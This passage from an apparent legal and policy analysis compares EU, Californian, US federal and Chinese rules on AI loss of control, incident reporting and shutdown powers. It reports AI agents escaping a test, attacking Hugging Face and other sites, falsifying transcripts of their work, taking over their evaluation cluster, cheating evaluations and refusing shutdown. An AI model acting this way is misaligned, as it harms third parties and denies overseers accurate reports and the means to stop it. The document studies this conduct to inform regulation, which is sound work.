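As far as is publicly known, the Hugging Face attack killed nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the Act's definition, OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only if it seriously harmed property or breached a duty that protects fundamental rights. It might have breached such a duty if the agents read personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Under the Code, however, OpenAI had five days to report the attack because it was a serious cyberattack.

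The Code's glossary complicates this, because it gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. A company could argue that a cyberattack is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms in the Act, and that the Code merely sets the deadline. But the separate entry for cyberattacks would then have little purpose. The Code also says that readers should interpret it in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours treating cyberattacks as reportable even without those harms.

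The Commission seems to favour the broader view as well. In November 2025 it published a reporting template that follows the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists cyberattacks and stolen weights among the things providers must report. But a template cannot amend the Act, and a court might still read it narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in Lawfare that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

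More detailed guidance exists only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how makers of these systems should report incidents, and does not deal with Article 55. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident. Actions by different agents can add up to serious harm even if none is serious by itself. That assumption was less of a problem in the Hugging Face attack, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

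### Models that never reach the market

The internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face was not for sale. Article 2(8) of the Act, which Apollo Research quotes, exempts "research, testing or development activity" on models before companies place them on the market or put them into service. OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during such activity.

The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had planned a test in an enclosure, but its model escaped into the real world. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about whether the Act needs an amendment to cover such cases. A court could hold that the exemption protects the test only while it stays inside the enclosure. That would fit the Act's purpose, since outsiders cannot protect themselves from an experiment they have never heard of. However, the text exempts the developer's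 activity, and OpenAI's staff were still conducting a test when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

A company can also place a model on the market without selling it. According to Freshfields, the Commission's examples include offering a model through a website or app and some kinds of internal use. In *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, the law firm Weil explains that a financial company whose staff use a model to advise clients has placed it on the market, because the model is essential to the service and affects the clients, whereas a company whose staff use one to draft internal reports has not. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns that unreleased models may fall under the Act.

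By this logic, OpenAI's internal model might have been on the market if the company relied on it to run ChatGPT, but probably not if the company had only tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, is an easier case because OpenAI had released it to the public two days earlier. If that release included the EU, OpenAI could hardly claim the model was not yet on the market.

It would be odd if the duty to report the same attack depended on which model carried out most of it. A developer that keeps its most dangerous model in-house might have fewer duties than one that sells a weaker model. The Code avoids this result by having signatories manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But signing is voluntary, and the Code cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2(8) excludes.

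### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

The RubyGems incident happened in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, the registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files. The public learned of OpenAI's role only in September, when independent security researchers published an account of it. They alleged that the agents had also tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

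OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It said it could not confirm the allegation about the flaw. Even if the tasks were harmless, the registry had to remove hundreds of malicious files. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had not filed a formal report, according to a Commission spokesperson, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

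Under the Act's own definition, OpenAI has a reasonable argument that it did not have to report the incident. A four-day freeze on new accounts is not obviously serious harm to property, and a software registry may not be critical infrastructure. Under the broader reading, the incident appears reportable if the researchers are right. OpenAI had publicly confirmed its agents' involvement by 12 September, so the five-day deadline had probably passed when Euractiv published its article. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly.

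Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another incident to the Commission. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over DseWiki, a German site for software developers, and used it to exchange links and answers. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) and Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) took this report to be about the wiki. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. Euractiv's account is more specific and probably right.

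Hennis doubts that the wiki episode meets the Act's definition, but points out that the Code also covers "near misses", which the Act never mentions. Developers do not have to report a near miss separately, but if it suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, they must reassess their safety framework. The incidents at RubyGems and DseWiki were arguably warnings of this kind, because agents used other people's websites in ways the owners had not allowed. If OpenAI knew about them before July, it should have considered whether its hacking tests were still safe. The AI Office can ask for evidence that it did.

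### Powers and penalties

The Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 are binding. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act but is not conclusive proof, and the European Commission expects companies that have not signed to explain how they comply by other means. The Article 55 duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market by then, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

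The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. For the uses banned in Article 5, the maximum is 7 per cent.

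The Commission has to show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A prosecutor under the CFAA would have to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in, while the Commission would only have to prove, for example, that the company carelessly failed to assess the risk or file a report. The Commission would not need to decide whether an agent can intend anything. These rules would not normally cover the user who orders a break-in or the man who sets an agent loose, because neither is a provider.

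By mid-October the Commission had not publicly fined anyone under these powers. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. The requests were not findings that anyone had broken the law. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the companies' answers on safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU already had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control.

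The AI Office may not have enough staff to use its enforcement powers. In July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 more. The experts who led the work on the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. A small office depends heavily on what companies tell it, and independent researchers, rather than OpenAI, revealed what had happened at RubyGems and DseWiki. However, Fortune also reported that the Commission could interview companies' employees and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

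### Is loss of control too speculative to regulate?

One objection to the EU regulating loss of control is that no AI system has permanently escaped human control, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 could not do so. Without past cases, a developer's estimate of the probability is largely guesswork. A rule that relies on such estimates may burden honest companies and let others choose estimates that suit them. Regulating misuse is easier to justify because police and companies have seen many cases.

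The Code applies the precautionary principle, which supports acting on a serious risk before the scientific evidence is complete. It tells signatories to consider where AI development is heading as well as what current models can do. This makes sense for irreversible harm, since proof might come only after the harm has happened. Precaution can justify almost any restriction if taken far enough, but the Code also requires measures to be proportionate to the risk, and most of its duties are to investigate, document and report.

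The events of 2026 have also weakened the objection. They show that agents can leave a test environment, attack strangers and falsify records of their own work, all of which would make a more serious escape harder to stop. A developer can test for these behaviours without predicting a catastrophe. People regained control each time, so the events do not show that a permanent loss of control is likely.

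The point about guesswork is still a good one. A grade such as "moderate" is weak grounds for keeping a useful model off the market, and two careful developers could reach different grades from the same tests. Better data on escapes and near misses would help, but the Act defines a serious incident so narrowly that companies could keep much of that data to themselves.

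## Shutdown powers from SB 1047 to California's 2026 report

Planning and reporting duties do little to stop an agent in the middle of an attack. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026 his administration proposed a stronger measure that would let state officials order a shutdown themselves. A shutdown can end both misuse and loss of control, but only if someone still controls the computers running the model.

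### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as some expensive adaptations of those models. Before starting to train such a model, the developer had to have the "capability to promptly enact a full shutdown".

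A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included exact copies, altered copies and copies combined with other software. The duty began before training, so it would have applied to an unreleased model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, if that model was large and expensive enough.

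The developer would have decided when to use the switch. The bill required it to write and follow a safety protocol that described in detail when it would shut a model down, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. If a developer refused to stop a dangerous model, the attorney general could have sued it for breaking its protocol or failing to take reasonable care, and asked a court for an injunction. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power could have owed up to $20 million for a first violation.

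The shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. A developer cannot guarantee that it can shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so a wider duty would have effectively banned releasing weights. But the bill did not define "controlled". If an agent copied its model's weights to a rented server, the developer could have argued that it no longer controlled the copy and so did not need to be able to shut it down. The developer might still have had to report the copy, because the bill required developers to report an "escape of the model weights" as a safety incident within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

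Developers that released their weights would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, whether or not they controlled those derivatives.

SB 1047 also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. An operator could then have stopped a stolen copy of a model without the developer's help. A California State Assembly analysis links the shutdown requirement to a duty to "know your customer". But that requirement applied only when a customer used enough computing power to *train* a covered model, and running one takes far less. The man in the fourth break-in, who rents computers for an agent without safeguards, would probably have stayed below that level.

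### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to PYMNTS's *California Governor Blocks AI Safety Bill, Calls for More Targeted Approach*. He added that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", in a passage quoted by the California State Assembly.

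These reasons have little to do with shutdown. If small models can also be dangerous, that is a reason to extend the duty to them, but it does not explain why the developer of a large model should be unable to stop it. The demand for evidence was more persuasive in 2024 than it is after the escapes of 2026. Several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed the bill, according to CalMatters, while more than 100 employees of AI companies had urged Newsom to sign it.

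SB 53, the compromise he signed a year later, does not require a means of shutdown.

### The November 2026 report

Newsom returned to the idea after the break-ins by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 18 September 2026, he issued Executive Order N-9-26, which gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including how to require an emergency shutdown mechanism, popularly called a "kill switch". Four outside experts advised the agencies. One of them, former White House chief digital officer Jason Goldman, counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

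The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. It recommends giving state officials power to halt a model immediately. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would need "compelling evidence" of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer would have first responsibility for containing a problem. According to the newspaper Al Bayan, officials would step in only in exceptional cases where the developer could not or would not act.

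A serious risk of losing control would be enough to justify a shutdown even if nobody had been hurt, whereas SB 53 mostly addresses loss of control after someone has been killed or injured. The phrase "human control" also suggests that any human's control counts, even a thief's. If a thief ran a stolen model skilfully, officials would therefore have to show that he posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

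An order would take effect at once and remain in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer obtained a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. For example, they could have an account closed if a thief was using it to copy hospital records, and leave the model running for everyone else. They could also stop a test that AI agents were escaping from without touching the developer's public chatbot. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency agency, Cal OES, would then investigate the incident and update its safety guidance.

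Officials would depend heavily on the developer for evidence, so the report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. A shorter deadline helps only if the developer knows what its model is doing. A 48-hour deadline would not have produced a report during the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were carrying it out.

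Licensed auditors might notice a problem earlier because they would assess models throughout development. They would also give regulators their unredacted findings. But Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report suggests that the state could assign auditors to companies and revoke the licences of those that lack independence.

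### Proving that the switch works

Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down. They would prepare protocols with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. SB 1047 required a shutdown capability and an annual compliance audit, but it did not specifically require testers to check whether a model could resist shutdown.

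A tester could give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway through, then look for programs still running and files it had sent elsewhere. Repeating the test with a strong incentive for the agent to finish would make it more informative. Such tests are good at finding shutdown mechanisms that don't work, but they are less reliable as evidence that a model will never resist shutdown, because it may behave differently when it detects a test.

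The report would also let the state limit the use of AI to design AI. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes "recursive self-improvement" as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. A cap based on that wording would be easy to avoid, since a company could have an engineer glance at each design and approve it. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. But such a limit would slow automated research into safer models as well as more powerful ones.

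The recommendations are not law, and California officials cannot issue these shutdown orders today. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra wants to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation but, in the statement CalMatters quotes, did not endorse the shutdown power.

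Voters might also be able to create a similar power. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* describes a proposed ballot measure for a state commission that could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm. It could also delay a company's plans to expand its AI's capabilities in limited circumstances, which would let the commission act before an emergency began.

### Federal bills

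In Congress, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. He said it would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill could still advance through the slower ordinary process.

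Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as another delay but conceded that his bill was imperfect, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. Paul's worry is a good reason to define "advanced" carefully. But if the duty depends on a sale, as Kennedy's summary suggests, it may not apply to a model that a developer only tests internally.

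Another federal bill would give the decision to the government. Lawmakers from both parties introduced it on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face attack. *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* (Varona, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Capability is a much broader ground than imminent danger, because a model that could help design a weapon has that capability even when its safeguards work and nobody is misusing it.

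| Proposal | Who decides | When | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developer, or a court if the attorney general sues | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's November report | Developer first, then state officials | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing human control | Recommendation only |
| Kennedy's bill | Developer | When a system becomes uncontrollable, as Kennedy describes it | Fast-track request blocked |
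| Homeland Security bill | Federal department | System deemed capable of catastrophic harm | Introduced in July |

### When a shutdown would work

A developer that is able to stop its model can do so whenever it wants. The state's power to order a shutdown matters when the developer is unwilling, perhaps because it doubts the danger or would lose too much money. If the developer has lost control of the model, an order will not restore its ability to shut the model down.

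Shutdown works best against misuse of a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls and which customers use over the internet. In the ordered break-in, the developer can close the thief's account. Anthropic did this to the GTG-1002 hackers without shutting off Claude for everyone else. A state order would help if a developer knew about the thief but kept serving him because he paid well. Even then, closing his account might only delay him, because he could switch to another company's model.

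Sometimes closing accounts is not enough. Suppose someone publishes a trick that makes a hosted model explain how to build a biological weapon, and thousands of people try it. The developer may not be able to tell the dangerous users from the curious ones in time. It would then be reasonable to take the model offline until engineers fix the problem, and if the developer refused, officials would have a strong case for ordering it to do so.

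An agent that escapes from a test can often still be stopped in the same way. If its model runs on the developer's machines, the agent needs them to choose each step, even when it is attacking a stranger's server. Switching them off stops the agent everywhere, although programs it has already planted may keep running. The same is true of an agent that breaks into a system during an ordinary task, if it relies on a hosted model. In both cases, the difficulty is noticing the break-in soon enough.

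The agents may also interfere with the shutdown switch. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident took over the cluster running their evaluation. A stop command sent through that cluster might never have arrived. The shutdown mechanism should therefore be separate from the network under test, and staff should be able to cut the power by hand. A law that required only that the developer have a shutdown command would not guarantee either safeguard.

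Released weights are much harder to deal with. Ordering the developer to stop the man in the fourth break-in would achieve nothing, because it has no way to do so. It could build a shutdown switch into the software it distributes with the weights, but he could run the weights with different software. A court could order him to stop the agent if the police found him and he were still able to stop it. The most useful order would go to the company renting him the computers, which would only have to find the right machines and turn them off, without needing to understand the model. If he used his own computer or a data centre in an uncooperative country, California could do very little.

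The hardest case is a model that has copied its own weights to other servers. Shutting down the original does not affect the copies, and one surviving copy could make more. Officials would have to find every computer running a copy and persuade or compel its owner to shut the copy down, probably in several countries. According to the November report, models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. But large models need a lot of computing power, which limits where copies can run and gives cloud companies a chance to notice them.

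A shutdown power has largely failed once people have lost control in Bengio and colleagues' strict sense. It is useful earlier, while the model still runs on machines that people control. This supports the report's decision to let officials act on a serious *risk* of losing control, and it makes the advance tests more important than the shutdown order itself.

### Mistakes, abuse and fair procedure

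Officials who act early will sometimes be wrong. They might shut down a model because it seemed to be copying itself, then learn that an engineer had scheduled a routine backup. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in about $100 million a day, so even a short mistaken shutdown would be expensive, and its customers would have losses too. The least-restrictive rule reduces this cost, since officials could begin by blocking outgoing transfers while they checked. Requiring compelling evidence also makes mistaken shutdowns less likely, though a lower standard such as credible evidence would let officials act in time in more emergencies.

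Shutting down a model could itself hurt people. If hospitals rely on a model to check prescriptions and it suddenly stops, doctors may miss a dangerous combination of drugs. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. An exemption for hospitals would be a mistake, because a model that was out of control might do the most damage there. A better rule would require hospitals and power companies to have a backup that does not depend on the same model. They need one anyway, since computer systems also fail for ordinary reasons.

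Politicians could also abuse the power. A governor could threaten to shut down a company whose chatbot criticised him, or keep an order in force long after the danger had passed. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that legislators should settle the threshold, scope and duration of such powers before an emergency. It says the trigger should be objective and verifiable, and that a company's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. It cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

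Independent scrutiny is a sensible requirement, but it has to be fast. The company's warning may be the only evidence in the first hours of an AI's escape, and auditors who already work with the company could check it much sooner than a new panel of experts. Leaving the shutdown power with companies, as Kennedy proposes, would avoid political abuse, but companies also have the most to lose from a shutdown.

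Refusing to create a specific shutdown power would not necessarily prevent abuse either. Many state emergency laws define disasters broadly enough to include "man-made" events, and some let governors commandeer private property, as Cato notes. A governor who feared an AI catastrophe might use one of those laws, which have fewer limits suited to AI, so a narrow statute could protect developers better. The California proposal would be safer if each order expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it, because officials would otherwise decide for themselves when the danger had passed.

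Developers could also object that the state would be punishing them before they had a hearing. American law sometimes allows this in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials halt mining immediately if it put the public in imminent danger, with a prompt hearing afterwards. A shutdown order could follow the same pattern. A judge can visit a mine and understand the danger fairly easily, but the danger from a model may depend on disputed tests and thousands of pages of transcripts. A cautious judge might leave an order in place because she could not tell whether lifting it was safe. The developer would then have little chance of winning at its hearing, unless the court had its own expert who could examine the model quickly.

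## A United States Senate bill and China's safety framework

Officials who can shut down a model because people are losing control of it need a definition of loss of control. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the US Senate, defines it with a list of seven behaviours. China's AI Safety Governance Framework names the same danger and recommends ways to prevent it. Neither is currently binding, because the Senate has not passed the bill and the Chinese framework is only guidance.

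### The bill's definitions

Senator Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, a year before Hawley's bill on hacking by agents. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test how likely an AI system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One kind of incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system does any of the following:

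- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators established
- changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended
- pursues goals other than the ones they intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

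The Senate bill treats "scheming behavior" as a separate kind of incident, defined as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight. The agents that falsified their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack would be an obvious example. SB 53 excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but the Senate bill does not, which makes sense for a testing programme. The words "to deceive" suggest a purpose, so testers would have to decide whether a model that wrongly reports finishing a job was being deceptive or had made a mistake.

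The bill is much narrower on misuse. It lists the risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government will turn a system into a weapon. An ordinary thief who orders an agent to steal patient files is probably none of these. His crime would still count if it threatened critical infrastructure, because the bill also lists that risk, along with significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

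### Testing before release

The duties would fall on anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. They would start when a developer took steps to begin training. The developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, weights and design details.

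The man who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model might therefore count as a developer if the model is large enough and removing safeguards is a substantial modification, although he does not count as one under SB 53. He is unlikely to volunteer for a federal test, however. The reference to commerce makes it harder to cover the developer in the test escape, because OpenAI could argue that its unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack was not for use in commerce.

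Government testers would try to bypass each model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. Where feasible, they would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks. The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has experience with the classified testing the bill calls for.

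The bill would ban a model's release only if the developer had failed to take part or to supply what the department asked for. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would block release until the model met safety criteria, but the text sets no such condition. A developer could learn that its model had disabled every shutdown mechanism in the tests and release it the next day. If the model then caused harm, the test report would be strong evidence of what the developer knew, although secrecy might keep parts of it out of court.

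Anyone who broke these rules would owe at least $1 million per day. A month of refusing to take part would cost at least $30 million, far more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers, but calls it a de facto regulatory scheme because it requires developers to provide information and imposes fines. It also notes that the bill provides no new money. Without more money, the department could be short of staff, and the bill does not specify whether a developer may release a model while the department is still testing it. If developers must wait for the result, a staff shortage could delay a release as effectively as a licensing authority could.

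The programme is meant to produce evidence for later rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, covering standards, certification and licences. It would also have to prepare options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to emerge. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing first and regulating later would partly address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. However, the government would hold copies of the most dangerous models' weights, creating another place from which they could be stolen.

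Neither chamber has passed the bill, according to The Lobby News' tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The page also lists hearings in the Homeland Security Committee, although the Senate first referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

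### Would an ordinary error count?

A chatbot that writes 130 words when a user asks for a 100-word summary has behaved contrary to its instruction. If the user counts as an "operator", a term the bill does not define, this fits the literal wording of the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario. The same is true of a chatbot that invents a court case after its developer told it to cite only real ones.

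A bug in conventional software fits the definition less easily. If a programmer types in the wrong tax rate, the program still does what its code requires, though it may deviate from a rule in the designers' specification. A large model isn't programmed line by line. Its developer trains it and then gives it rules and instructions, so most of its mistakes depart from those rules or instructions.

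The definition also gives strange results for misuse. If a thief orders an agent to break into the records company, the agent deviates from its developer's rule against hacking if it obeys, and disobeys the person operating it if it refuses. Both outcomes count as loss-of-control scenarios. SB 53 has a similar ambiguity, but it doesn't matter in most such cases because SB 53 sets a high threshold for harm. In the Senate bill, six of the seven items do not mention harm.

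A court could narrow the definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritant chemicals on another woman's car and mailbox. The statutory definition of a "chemical weapon" covered what she used, but the US Supreme Court held that she had not used one, partly because nobody would ordinarily use the term that way. A judge might similarly decide that nobody would call an overlong summary a loss of control. A developer could also argue that the word "otherwise" in the last item means that all the other behaviours must be harmful to humanity too. That reading would exclude the chatbot, but it would probably also exclude the attack on Hugging Face.

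The definition's breadth would do limited harm at first, because the bill does not require a fine or even a report after an incident. The department would use the definition to decide what to measure. But if testers applied it literally, they would find that almost every model was nearly certain to cause a loss-of-control scenario. That finding would be useless to Congress, so testers would have to count the serious behaviours separately.

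The Senate bill's definition would do more harm in a reporting law. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill from July, treats loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" even if it injures nobody. SB 53 uses the same term for incidents that developers must report. If Congress combined such a reporting duty with the Senate bill's definition, developers might have to report millions of conversations just because the results were disappointing.

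*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of loss of control over AI in Chinese writing, but identified two meanings of the general term "loss of control". The first is that a thing fails to work according to set rules or people's wishes, and the second is that people lose the ability to steer and manage it. The Senate bill mostly uses the first meaning, which includes ordinary errors. The EU's Code uses the second, since it concerns whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

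Under the second meaning, the overlong summary is not a loss of control, because the user can ask for a shorter one. The bill's items on changing safety constraints and subverting shutdown come closer to this meaning, but they could also cover mistakes. For example, an agent told to free up memory on a server might switch off a monitoring program because it was the largest one running. A drafter could exclude such cases by counting an incident only if the system concealed what it did or carried on after someone tried to correct it. That test would miss a break-in that ended before anyone noticed, so unauthorised entry into someone else's computer should count separately.

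### The 2023 order and the 2026 accord

The federal government had used a definition based on capability before, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order applied to large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing serious risks to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such risks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people using these abilities. Developers had to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests.

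This definition avoided the problem with ordinary errors, since miscounting words does not show that a chatbot can escape control. But a capability is harder to observe than an act, and the order used training computation as a provisional threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. FedScoop noted that the two senators proposed their bill as Trump was moving away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach.

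In September 2026 Trump adopted a voluntary alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves, and the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor would go beyond what SB 53 requires, if the companies kept their promise. The accord does not bind other developers, and a court could not enforce it or fine a company that ignored it.

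The promises could still have legal effects elsewhere. A company that advertised audits it never carried out could face a deception claim like California's against OpenAI.

### Where China's framework puts misuse and loss of control

Version 2.0 of China's framework appeared on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260, which writes many of the country's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency centre published it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, guided the work, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

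SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes three classes of risk. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, application risks come from how people use it, and derivative risks are its wider effects on society and the environment. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* summarizes the framework as treating help with nuclear or biochemical weapons as an application risk and AI that escapes human control as a derivative risk, in the same class as job losses and electricity use. China Daily reports that the drafters would not rule out AI becoming self-aware and trying to break free.

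This placement makes loss of control look like a remote consequence of AI's spread. The agent that entered the Medicare portal only needed to be persistent and poorly restricted, not self-aware. An incident like this fits better among the flaws and application risks that engineers can address now.

The vocabulary can also mislead a foreign reader. The framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The phrase refers to the risk that terrorists might get this knowledge from an AI system, which is misuse.

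The framework recommends different measures for misuse and loss of control. To keep weapons knowledge from terrorists, developers should exclude sensitive material from the training data. The framework recognises that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but it recommends little more than better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. For loss of control, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and human control at critical stages so that people make the final decision.

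TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It gives more attention to agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that agents and robots now have their own entries among the application risks. An appendix recommends giving each agent a unique identity and only the access it needs, and having a person approve high-risk operations. Organisations that retire an agent should cancel its credentials and remove any processes still running. Version 3.0 also discusses models that cheated in evaluations and refused shutdown commands.

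Human approval could stop the agent that was only asked for hospital waiting times. If using a newly found password counted as a high-risk operation, the agent would have to ask first, and an honest user would presumably say no. The requirement would not stop the thief, who would say yes. People may also approve operations without paying much attention, as the GTG-1002 hackers' quick reviews showed. A unique identity would help the police only if the agent's owner had registered it.

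These measures have the advantage of not requiring a definition of loss of control. A person who must approve every deletion of a database can stop one whether it results from a hacker's command, an agent's bad judgement or an ordinary bug.

### What binds anyone in China

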